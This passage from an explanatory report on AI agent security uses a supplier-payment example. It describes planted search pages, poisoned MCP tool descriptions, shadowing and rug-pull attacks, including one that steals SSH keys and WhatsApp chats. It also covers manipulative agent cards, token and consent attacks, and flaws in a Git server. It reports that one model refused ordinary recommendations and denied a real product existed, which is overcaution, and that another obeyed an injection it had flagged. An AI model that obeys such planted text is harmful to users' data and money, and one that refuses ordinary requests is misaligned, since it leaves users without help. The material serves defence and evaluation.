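Newer models also needed the lookup tool that lists every match. In the original version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations when the lookup returned the other customer first. When the lookup listed every match, they never changed the wrong account, but they completed only 11 of the 80 tasks, mostly because they asked for an email address that the simulated customer did not have.

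A survey of 418 real lookup tools suggests that the exact fault in tau-bench is rare. Only four tools clearly returned just the first of several possible matches, and three of those were in benchmarks. A less noticeable fault is common, as 40 per cent of the MCP and toolkit tools that limit their results gave no sign that more existed. In 73 of those 85 tools, the underlying service supplied such a sign but the tool's code dropped it. Most of the 85 return at least ten records, so they would list two suppliers with the same name but could omit an eleventh invoice. Language models classified the tools, and a researcher who checked 20 agreed with both labels on 18. Zhao and colleagues also found that MCP has no standard field for marking a tool result as partial, and they recommend adding one.

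### Two suppliers called Northfield

Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay Northfield's invoice, and the firm has two suppliers with that name. The invoice came from the one that sells packaging, but an unrelated company that services the boiler is also called Northfield. Both have confirmed bank accounts on file.

If the search returns only the boiler company, the agent may pay the packaging invoice into the boiler company's account. The firm's rule that money may go only to confirmed accounts would not stop this, because that account is confirmed. The phone call would not help either, because the boiler company would truthfully say that it had not changed banks and read out the account number on file. The firm might then conclude that the packaging company's email was a fraud, even if it was genuine.

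If the search lists both suppliers, the agent can ask the manager which one sent the invoice, and say what each company sells so the manager can tell them apart. The agent should ask the manager rather than the sender of the email, because the manager is entitled to see both records and a reply to the sender could give an outsider the other supplier's details.

The firm could also build something like the street check. The host passes the lookup the domain that its mail server verified, and the lookup returns a supplier only if exactly one record has that domain. Otherwise it returns nothing and a person looks into it. A tax number or an old invoice number would be a weaker test, since an impostor may know it.

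If the manager is away, the host could schedule the payment for the next day and immediately notify the manager that two suppliers matched. This meets the third condition of the standard, provided the manager can read the notice and cancel in time. Because agents so often failed to disclose their doubts, the host should send the notice itself.

### Search results that an attacker has planted

Anyone can publish a page that a web search might return, whereas a firm controls its own supplier database. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one bad page appears among genuine results. In a separate sample of ordinary searches, 380 of 8,933 top results came from content farms or similar sites, so an agent may encounter such a page even when nobody is attacking it.

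Dong and colleagues tested 17 models on 300 cases in September and November 2025. When a program searched for the user's question and gave the model the results, the attack success rate averaged 63.1 per cent. It fell to 49.3 per cent when the models could run their own searches. In the first setup, false information succeeded 72.9 per cent of the time and injected instructions 55.3 per cent. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed in 4.6 per cent of cases when it ran its own searches. These rates overstate the danger of an average bad page, because the team kept only cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B.

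Further searching helped when the model actually did it. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 74.3 per cent of cases when it was allowed up to nine searches but could stop earlier, and in 36.7 per cent when it had to use all nine. Warning the model about unreliable pages had little effect. Filtering the results beforehand with GPT-4.1-mini cut the rate at which bad pages misled the model by about half, although the filter caught only 44.2 per cent of those pages.

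Chen and colleagues went further in June 2026 and tested groups of planted pages. They assumed the attacker could publish pages and get at least one into the search results for the user's question and closely related questions. They also assumed the attacker could not change the search engine, take over government sites or Wikipedia, or see the agent's system prompt and memory. The questions concerned health, finance, law and consumer technology, and an attack counted as successful if the agent recommended the attacker's invented product or service.

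| Model | All six attacks | Three planted pages that agree | Three planted pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
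| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

A single page with forged credentials succeeded 14.2 per cent of the time on average, and hidden commands succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. When the planted pages cited one another, the agent's answer moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15 per cent of the cases where it did not recommend the product.

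The rates cover only cases where the attacker's pages are already in the search results, so they are not estimates of how often users meet such attacks. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite a sample of the pages, and this changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results.

A model that resists false search results can also reject ordinary ones. In a smaller test, users asked which skill to install for the assistant OpenClaw. Given ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or such a skill existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered well in all ten. When three planted pages praised an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and gave the install command, while Claude refused every time.

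### When a second source adds evidence

Chen and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt instructing the model to require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent against MiniMax M2.7. But an attacker who controls three pages can appear to meet that requirement, because the model cannot identify who wrote them.

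The value of a second source depends on whether it could have turned out differently. Suppose a report is *L* times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by *L*, so after *n* reports

odds after = odds before × *L*^*n*

If the odds start at 1 to 4 and *L* is 4, one report makes the claim 50 per cent likely, and three independent reports make it about 94 per cent likely. If the second and third reports copied the first, the claim is still only 50 per cent likely. If an attacker would have published all three whether or not the claim was true, *L* is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

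*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) suggests tracing each source back to where its support for the claim came from. Reprints, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release count as one source, while separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as different sources even if they reach the same conclusion.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9 per cent of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. They then asked four models whether each of 80 false claims about invented people was true. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

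| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note about the shared source, but the researchers supplied that note, and real search results seldom include one. Without it, the model accepted every false claim presented in three different wordings, which an attacker can easily produce with a language model.

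Copies had no such effect in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Repeating one planted source up to three times left the success rate against Gemini 3 Flash roughly unchanged, whereas one, two and three distinct sources gave rates of 39, 55 and 77 per cent. The outlet names probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Metales and colleagues attributed their copies to three outlets. When they attributed all three copies to one outlet instead, Llama accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62 per cent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most models discount exact repetition. So models can often recognise an exact repeat, but they can mistake it for confirmation when it is reworded and attributed to different outlets.

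Software can remove some copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues grouped reports that seemed to share a source and passed on one from each group. In a test with real articles and inserted claims, phi4 then accepted 9 per cent of copied lies, down from between 57 and 67 per cent. Its acceptance rate fell to 14 per cent for reworded lies, or 34 per cent when the rewrites included invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 points. The method does not help against separate pages that an attacker has written from scratch, which the researchers describe as an unsolved problem.

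Shared mistakes are another clue that sources have copied each other. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier work that detected copying between websites from the false values they shared. If two directories list the same wrong house number for Northfield, they probably did not find it separately. Simply instructing a model to count copies once is less reliable because the instruction can also weaken the effect of evidence that is not a copy, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026).

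Asking several agents does not help if they have all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time. Neither a majority vote nor a judge with access to the original material brought the rate below 50 per cent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated a system that treated every report as independent. The system's probability estimates worsened rapidly as the number of reports from a single origin grew. The dependence between reports was built into the simulation, so it illustrates the arithmetic but does not measure how real agents behave.

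The email about the new bank account, the attached invoice and the linked page count as one source, since the same person probably wrote all three. An online directory that lists the same phone number adds nothing if it copied the page or lets companies edit their own entries. A call to the number already on file counts as a second source.

### Results that were once true

The firm's records may include a dozen successful payments to Northfield's old account. These records are good evidence that the account was Northfield's, and the email's sender had no part in producing them. But they cannot show that Northfield still uses the account.

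If suppliers change banks at a steady rate of *λ* a year, the chance that an account number confirmed *t* years ago is still current is

e^(−*λt*)

At an assumed rate of 5 per cent a year, this is about 95 per cent after one year and 78 per cent after five. An old record is therefore a reason to question the new number, but its age is a reason to call rather than simply reject the change.

An agent should not simply prefer the newest result, because an impostor's message will usually be newer than the genuine record. Genuine updates may not counteract a false page, either. Dong and colleagues found that a false page remained effective alongside newer genuine ones, and that changing the date they generated a page for made little difference.

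A page's author chooses the date on it. The host can record more dependable dates itself, such as when it fetched a result and when staff last confirmed a supplier's details. If that confirmation is older than the firm's limit, the host can require a new one before a large payment.

Results can also go out of date during a task. An agent may look up Northfield at the start, process twenty other invoices, and then pay using the account number still in its context. By then, staff may have corrected the record or blocked the supplier. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Sheng and colleagues (2026) in which agents acted on claims in files and logs without checking current evidence. The host can prevent a payment based on old data by rereading the record immediately beforehand and stopping if it has changed.

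An agent should take the same care with a search that finds nothing. If it searches for fraud warnings about an account opened last week and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the account is safe, because people may not have had time to report it.

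## What tools and agents say about themselves

To search for a supplier or pay one, the bookkeeping agent's model has to choose a tool, which it does by reading the description each tool's operator wrote. Northfield's payment server might offer a tool called `pay_invoice`, described as recommended for paying any Northfield invoice. Nobody at the firm using the agent wrote that description, and MCP has no way to check whether it is true.

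When a host connects to an MCP server, it asks for a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the arguments and may describe them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that the protocol doesn't limit a description's length or content. The host then adds the list to the context, usually before the agent starts work. A description can therefore affect how the agent uses its other tools, even if the agent never calls the tool being described.

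### Three attacks from April 2025

The security company Invariant Labs described three ways to exploit this in April 2025. The simplest is a poisoned description, which already contains a malicious instruction when the user installs the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers and also takes an argument called "sidenote". Its description contained instructions to read a settings file and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers, put both in the sidenote, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The coding assistant Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the whole argument, so the user could not see the key.

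In shadowing, a description from one server changes how the agent uses a tool from another. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. According to the adding tool's description, all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The bookkeeping firm could have the same problem with a free currency converter whose description includes a false requirement that the bank's transfer tool route every payment through a "clearing account".

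In a rug pull, the server's operator waits until the user has approved a harmless tool description and then replaces it. Invariant Labs described this attack on 1 April and demonstrated it a week later, combined with shadowing, in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The malicious server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The second time the server started, it sent a new description with an instruction to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's chat history. Cursor did not tell the user that the description had changed. It did ask the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", and the user had to scroll right to see the stolen text. Running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the agent never had to call its tool.

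### How often models obey a poisoned description

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first large measurement of attacks that use poisoned tools. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and added a poisoned tool to each test. They report 1,348 test cases, but the counts in their table of attack types add up to 1,497. They counted an attack as successful only if the model proposed a call that would carry out the malicious instruction using one of the server's legitimate tools. They did not execute the calls.

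The attack success rate averaged 36.5 per cent across 20 model settings and reached 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful attacks changed an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and worked 46.7 per cent of the time. Attacks that made the model add an unrelated call before the user's task worked 26.7 per cent of the time. Models almost never refused openly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3 per cent of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack. Qwen3-8b's attack success rate rose from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent when its reasoning mode was switched on.

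All of those models are old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran a newer test with 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 configurations of the software that developers use to build hosts. They planted a secret in a file, gave the agent working tools for reading files and sending web requests, and monitored a server that stood in for the attacker's. Attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict.

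| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The successful attacks varied in severity. The secret reached the attacker's server in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, and in another 487 the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In most of the rest, the agent called a tool on the malicious MCP server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the model put in those calls.

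The link Wang and colleagues saw between ability and weakness no longer holds in general. Anthropic's newest models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invested in safety training. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the description as a prompt injection but made the call anyway.

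Rates from the two studies are not comparable. DeepSeek-R1 failed 70.9 per cent of the time in *MCPTox* and 3.6 per cent of the time in the newer test. A low rate may mean that a model resists attacks, or only that it makes few tool calls in that setup. Both teams also used fixed attack texts, whereas MCP-ITP, an automated method cited by Shaikh and Montaruli, searches for better wording and reached a rate of 84.2 per cent.

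Little of the difference between host programs came from deliberate defences. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all 12 configurations and found none that checked tool descriptions for instructions or compared a new description with the previous one. Nine had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6 per cent, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked many of the scenarios before they reached a model. AG2's rate was 4.6 per cent because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all.

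### Malicious manifests and contaminated outputs

WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, lets websites offer tools too, by describing their functions to an agent working in the user's browser, where the user may already be logged in to a bank or a shop. In guidance for agent developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) distinguishes two dangers. A malicious manifest is a set of tool definitions with instructions hidden in the names, parameters or descriptions. A contaminated output comes from a legitimate site's tool but includes text that someone else wrote, such as a customer's comment. Huang (2025) made the same distinction earlier in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*.

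The firm should disconnect Northfield's tool if its manifest is malicious. If the tool is trustworthy but returns an invoice with a stranger's note attached, the firm can keep using it and treat the note as untrusted data. Invariant Labs also attacked WhatsApp in this second way, without a malicious server, by sending the user a message for the agent to read.

Attack text written for a tool's description often fails in a tool's output, and vice versa. Invariant Labs had to make its WhatsApp instruction look like the end of a message record before Cursor would follow it. When Wang and colleagues moved instructions from a benchmark of contaminated outputs into tool descriptions, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. They think this happened because the instructions did not specify when the model should act, whereas an effective description ties the action to a later event, such as the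 next file operation. A developer who has tested an agent against one kind of attack therefore knows little about how it handles the other.

Chrome's guidance combines fixed rules with measures that depend on a model:

- The host limits the length of tool results and restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task.
- It asks the user to confirm actions, and assumes that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly indicate otherwise.
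- It marks untrusted text with delimiters, or converts it to Base64, an encoding that stops an attacker from forging the closing delimiter but makes the text about a third longer.
- A classifier scans descriptions before the agent calls any tool, and scans the results afterwards.
- A second model, called a critic, compares each proposed call with the user's request, typically without seeing the untrusted text.

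The confirmation rule has a weakness, because the site writes the description and annotations. In a companion guide for websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends labeling tools that only read data, have serious consequences, or return other people's text. These labels help the agent handle contaminated outputs if the site is honest, but a malicious site can label a payment tool as read-only to avoid the confirmation. A host can guard against this by letting a site's labels add checks but never remove them.

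The companion guide also recommends keeping descriptions under 500 characters. The description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack was about twice that long, but some attacks in *MCPTox* fit in a single sentence.

### What agents publish about themselves

Agent cards pose the same problem on a larger scale, since a client may read cards from many organisations before choosing an agent for the task. *We Have All the Cards* checked the standard address for agent cards on 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people labelled 282 of the cards harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for an agent called Einstein, included an instruction in the middle of ordinary marketing text that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools.

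The researchers sorted the possible manipulations into ten kinds:

| Purpose | Manipulations |
|---|---|
| Getting chosen | Direct instructions to the client's model; unsupported boasts; text meant to sway a security checker |
| Misdescribing abilities | Skills that do something else; harmless skills that become dangerous in combination; skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
| Avoiding detection | Invisible or lookalike characters; large amounts of irrelevant text; misleading endpoints; missing or contradictory fields |

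They then tested nine language models as judges. In one test, on 260 synthetic cards that had all been manipulated, the judges' recall (the share they caught) ranged from 25.8 to 92.3 per cent. The table compares six of the judges on those cards and on the 310 real ones.

| Judge | Synthetic attacks caught | Suspicious or malicious real cards caught | Harmless real cards flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
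| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4 | 42.7% | 100% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

The synthetic set contained no harmless cards, so a judge that called every card malicious would have scored 100 per cent. Scoring was also stricter on this set, where a judge had to rate a malicious card "malicious", than on the real cards, where "suspicious" was enough. This partly explains Mistral Nemo's results. Even GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 14 real cards, along with the 25 it flagged correctly. In a third test, the researchers inserted attacks into 60 harmless real cards, and GPT-5.5 caught 97.0 per cent of the altered cards while flagging one of the 60 originals.

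These tests measured whether a judge recognised a manipulated card, not how often a client would have chosen the agent that published it.

A correctly signed card can contain lies, because the signature proves only who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Northfield might state on its card that its agent confirms bank details with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and the signature would be valid even if Northfield had invented the figure.

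### Which remedy stops which attack

The table assumes that the attacker operates the malicious server.

| Remedy | Poisoned from the start | Changed after approval | Shadowing another server's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at installation | Yes, if the reviewer sees the full text and notices | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pinning a hash of the description | No | Yes | Only if the instruction arrives in a later change |
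| Asking again when the description changes | No | Yes, if the person notices the new instruction | Only if the instruction arrives in a later change |
| Curated registry | Yes, if the curator reads what the server sends | Only if the curator checks each change | Yes, if the curator notices |
| Signature | No | No | No |
| Model as judge | Often | Often, if it checks each change | Often |

Reviewing descriptions at installation works only if the reviewer sees the exact text the model will receive. In Invariant Labs' demonstrations, users saw a shortened version. Even the full text may not be enough, because an attacker can split an instruction across several descriptions that each look harmless. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes one such attack, called ShareLock. A reviewer should therefore read all the descriptions together, and do so again whenever the firm adds a server.

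To pin a description, the host computes a hash, a short value that in practice changes whenever the text does, and stores it when the user approves the tool. On each new connection, the host computes the hash again and disables the tool if the two differ. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in its first warning. The hash should also cover the name, schema and annotations, since Shaikh and Montaruli found that instructions in annotations worked 24.3 per cent of the time. The host should also check for tools the server has added, because they have no stored hash. Pinning doesn't protect the user if the description was already malicious when they approved it.

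As with signatures, the host must put the text into a standard form before hashing it. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that 34 of 781 descriptions falsely appeared to have changed because a program compared hashes of raw text with stored hashes of text whose surrounding spaces had been removed.

A changed hash doesn't reveal whether the change is malicious, so someone has to look at it. Bharti's measurements suggest that this need not happen often. Over 89 days, he tracked the descriptions in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, and found that about 3.3 per cent changed within 30 days. If each server changed independently at that rate, a firm with 20 servers would have at least one change to review in

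1 − (1 − 0.033)^20

or about 49 per cent of months. The true number may be higher, because Bharti studied the short summaries in the registry and not the longer descriptions that servers send to agents. When a description changes, the host can show the old and new text side by side, which makes an added instruction easier to find than in a fresh copy of the whole description.

The difference between summaries and descriptions also limits what a registry can do. The registry's summary has at most 100 characters, while the model reads a separate description that the server sends when the agent connects. A curator who screens only the registry's entries would miss a poisoned description. The official registry also grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers during Bharti's study, or by about 174 a day, far too many for a few people to review closely. A bookkeeping firm could instead manage with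 its own list of a dozen approved servers.

Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that change most often is a poor way for curators to save effort. Rechecking the 5 per cent of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20 per cent of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new servers. He recommends rechecking whenever a hash changes and periodically reviewing the whole registry.

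A signature doesn't stop any of the three attacks when the attacker publishes the tool, because the attacker can sign the poisoned version too.

Automated checking is the only remedy in the table that can catch all three attacks without a person reading each description, but it misses some attacks and blocks some harmless tools. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in the text. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios, along with 7.2 per cent of 125 harmless descriptions. A language model used as a judge can recognise attacks without suspicious wording, but an attacker can write text to fool the judge as well as the agent. The judge in *We Have All the Cards* therefore had no tools or memory, so an attacker who fooled it could only cause a wrong verdict.

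The firm can also limit shadowing by loading fewer tools. If the currency converter's description is not in the context when the agent prepares a transfer, it cannot lead the agent to change the account number.

### Why a fixed description does not fix the behaviour

A description is text, while a tool's behaviour comes from code. Let *d*₀ be the description the firm approved and *d*ₜ the one the server sends today, and let *f*₀ and *f*ₜ be what the tool did then and does now. Matching hashes show that

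*d*ₜ = *d*₀

but they give no evidence that *f*ₜ = *f*₀.

If the tool runs on the firm's own computer, the host can pin the code too, by installing one exact version of the program and of every package it uses. Pinning does not cover anything the program fetches while it runs. A developer can also discard the operator's description and use a new one. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a system called TRUSTDESC that generates this description from the tool's code.

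With a remote tool, the firm never sees the code, and the operator can replace it at any time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists several ways a tool's behaviour could change while its description stays the same. The operator might add a backdoor, an attacker might compromise a package that the server depends on, or the behaviour might shift in steps too small to raise an alarm. Test calls may not reveal the change, because a server can work correctly for most customers and maliciously for one. Invariant Labs likewise noted that its own malicious server could have limited the attack to a short period or to chosen users.

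Northfield's `pay_invoice` tool might take only an invoice number and an amount, while Northfield's server sets which account receives the money. If a thief took over that server and changed the account, the tool's description, its hash and its signature would stay the same, and so would the agent's call. The host's rule against paying unconfirmed accounts would not catch the change, because the call contains no account number to check.

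The firm can avoid this by paying through its own bank's tool. That tool takes the account number as an argument, so the host can compare it with the supplier record. The bank's server is also remote, and the firm cannot pin its behaviour either, but the firm already trusts the bank with its money.

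## Authority and approval

When the bookkeeping agent pays Northfield through the bank's tool, the bank makes the transfer because the request comes with the firm's credentials. The bank cannot tell whether the account number came from the supplier record or from a stranger's email. Anyone who gets a number into that request can therefore spend the firm's money without permission.

The problem is older than language models. It takes its name from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

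### A compiler with two sources of authority

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a file called STAT in a system directory. So that it could do this, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were there too, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

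The code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became dangerous later, when Tymshare gave the compiler permission over the directory. Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made and finds a problem with each. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Banning only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and protecting those too would have meant updating the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

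Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Its permission over the directory was ambient authority, meaning authority that a program holds regardless of what it is doing.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protection. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that each name a resource and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have held one for STAT, and each customer would have supplied another for the output file. A customer without permission to write to BILL could not have supplied a capability for it.

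### Where the analogy fails for agents

An agent that has the finance manager's full bank login closely fits Hardy's confused deputy pattern. The email's sender names the account, and the agent sends that account to the bank in a request made with the login's permissions.

The firm could replace the login with something closer to a capability, such as permission to pay up to $2,000 into Northfield's confirmed account. The new account number in the email would be useless to the thief, because the agent could not pay into it.

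But the compiler only needed the right reference for each job, because its code would then always send statistics to one file and debugging output to the other. A model chooses its next action after reading text that an attacker may have written, so an attacker can persuade it to misuse a capability within its limits. The agent might pay Northfield for goods that never arrived, or pay the same invoice twice. If it held capabilities for thirty suppliers, a false note could lead it to pay the wrong one. In Leong's deletion experiment, a deceptive record similarly led models to delete files that their token allowed them to delete.

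Someone also has to decide which capabilities the agent gets. The manager asked it to pay the invoices that came in this week, without knowing which suppliers had sent one. If the model reads the mail and then requests permissions based on what it read, the attacker can influence that request as well. It is safer for the host to use ordinary code that grants permissions based on the supplier records.

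### Tokens that work at only one service

Most online services use access tokens, strings that a program presents as evidence of its permission. MCP bases its rules on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. Model Context Protocol (2026) assigns the job of issuing tokens to an authorization server, which the service's operator or another organisation may run. The process has four main steps:

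1. The host's MCP client requests a token and names the MCP server it wants to use, in a field called `resource`.
2. The authorization server asks the user for consent if necessary, then issues a token with that MCP server as its audience, the service that should accept it.
3. The client sends the token with each request to the MCP server.
4. The MCP server checks that it is the intended audience and rejects the token if it is not.

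Suppose the bookkeeping agent uses Northfield's payment server and the bank's server. If one token worked at both, Northfield, or an attacker who had taken over its server, could copy the token from a request and use it at the bank. The audience check prevents this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the `resource` field binds a token to a service only when the authorization server supports the feature, but it requires every MCP server to check the tokens it receives regardless.

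The check does not help if a thief steals the bank's own token, for example from a log, because the request would look legitimate to the bank. The specification therefore recommends tokens that expire quickly.

Tokens also have scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises starting with low-risk read access and requesting more when a task first needs it. The bookkeeping agent could then read balances all week and request the payment scope only when it had something to pay. However, if the server doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, the protocol's rules direct the client to request every scope the server lists. It is then up to the authorization server and the user to limit the grant.

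Some MCP servers are intermediaries that send the agent's requests on to another company's service. The easiest way to build one is to forward the client's token, but the MCP specification forbids this practice, called token passthrough. The intermediary must obtain a separate token for the other service, even if it only relays requests. With passthrough, the other service might rely on a token check that the intermediary never made, and its logs could show the wrong program as the source of the request. An attacker who broke into one service could also reuse its tokens at the others.

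An attacker may also run an authorization server. A host deals with many such servers over time, and the attacker can try to get the client to send the malicious server a code or token that a legitimate one issued. To prevent this, the client records which authorization server it is using before it sends the user there, then checks that the reply names the same server. The Agentic AI Foundation includes such checks among the changes in the July 2026 revision of MCP. They work only if the legitimate server includes its name in its replies.

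MCP also restricts the use of handles, which are identifiers that the model passes back to a server in later calls to keep track of something such as a shopping cart. Like a capability, a handle names a resource, but it grants no permission, and a server must not treat possession of one as proof of identity. The rule is sensible because the handle passes through the model's context, where an injected instruction could make the agent reveal it.

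### How an attacker can reuse someone's consent

An intermediary with its own token can itself become a confused deputy. Suppose the firm's agent reaches an online accounting service through an MCP proxy, an intermediary that serves many agents. The accounting service identifies the proxy by one fixed ID, whichever agent is using it. New agents can register with the proxy automatically. An attack could then work like this:

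1. The finance manager connects the firm's agent and approves the proxy on the accounting service's consent page. The accounting service saves a cookie in the manager's browser to remember the decision.
2. The attacker registers a program with the proxy and gives an address on the attacker's own server for replies.
3. The attacker sends the manager a link that starts an authorization request for this program, and the manager clicks it.
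4. The accounting service finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's ID and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the accounting service as the manager.

The manager approved the proxy but not the attacker's program. *Security Best Practices* therefore requires the proxy itself to ask the manager to approve each new program before it contacts the accounting service. The consent page must show the program's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The address is the most useful to the manager, because the attacker can choose any name. The July 2026 revision discourages automatic registration, but the attack still works against proxies that allow it and lack the consent page.

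### The flaws in Anthropic's Git server

A limit on a tool protects nothing unless a program enforces it. Anthropic maintains an MCP server that lets agents use Git, a program for tracking changes to code. Users could restrict the server to one repository, a folder that Git tracks, with the `--repository` setting. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that the code never checked the folder named in a tool call against this setting. An injected instruction could therefore direct the agent to any repository on the computer.

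Cyata, a security company, found two more flaws. A tool called `git_init` could turn any folder, including the one with the user's SSH keys, into a repository, and other tools could then read the folder's contents into the model's context. The tool for comparing versions passed its argument to Git without checking it, so an attacker could add an option that overwrote a file.

The flaws were worse in combination with another Anthropic server, which could write files but not make them executable. An attacker could have the agent create a Git repository and write a settings file for it. Git lets this file name a command that runs whenever someone adds a file to the repository, so the attacker could run a command by having the agent add one. A reviewer who examined the two servers separately could easily have missed this.

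Cyata reported the first findings in June 2025, and Anthropic initially marked the report as informative. Anthropic reopened it in July, after Cyata had shown that an attacker could overwrite files and run commands, and accepted it in September. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) records that version 2025.9.25 removed `git_init`. The other fixes came in December. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) gives 2025.12.17 as the version that enforces the repository setting, while Cyata and The Hacker News (2026) give 2025.12.18, so the later version is the safer choice. The server now follows any links to find the real locations of the requested and permitted folders, and checks that the requested folder is inside the permitted one.

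Before the fix, the server had ambient authority over every file its user could reach, despite the limit in the setting. Running the server in a sandbox with access to only the chosen folder would have protected the other files even without the check.

### Who spoke, who authorized and who acts

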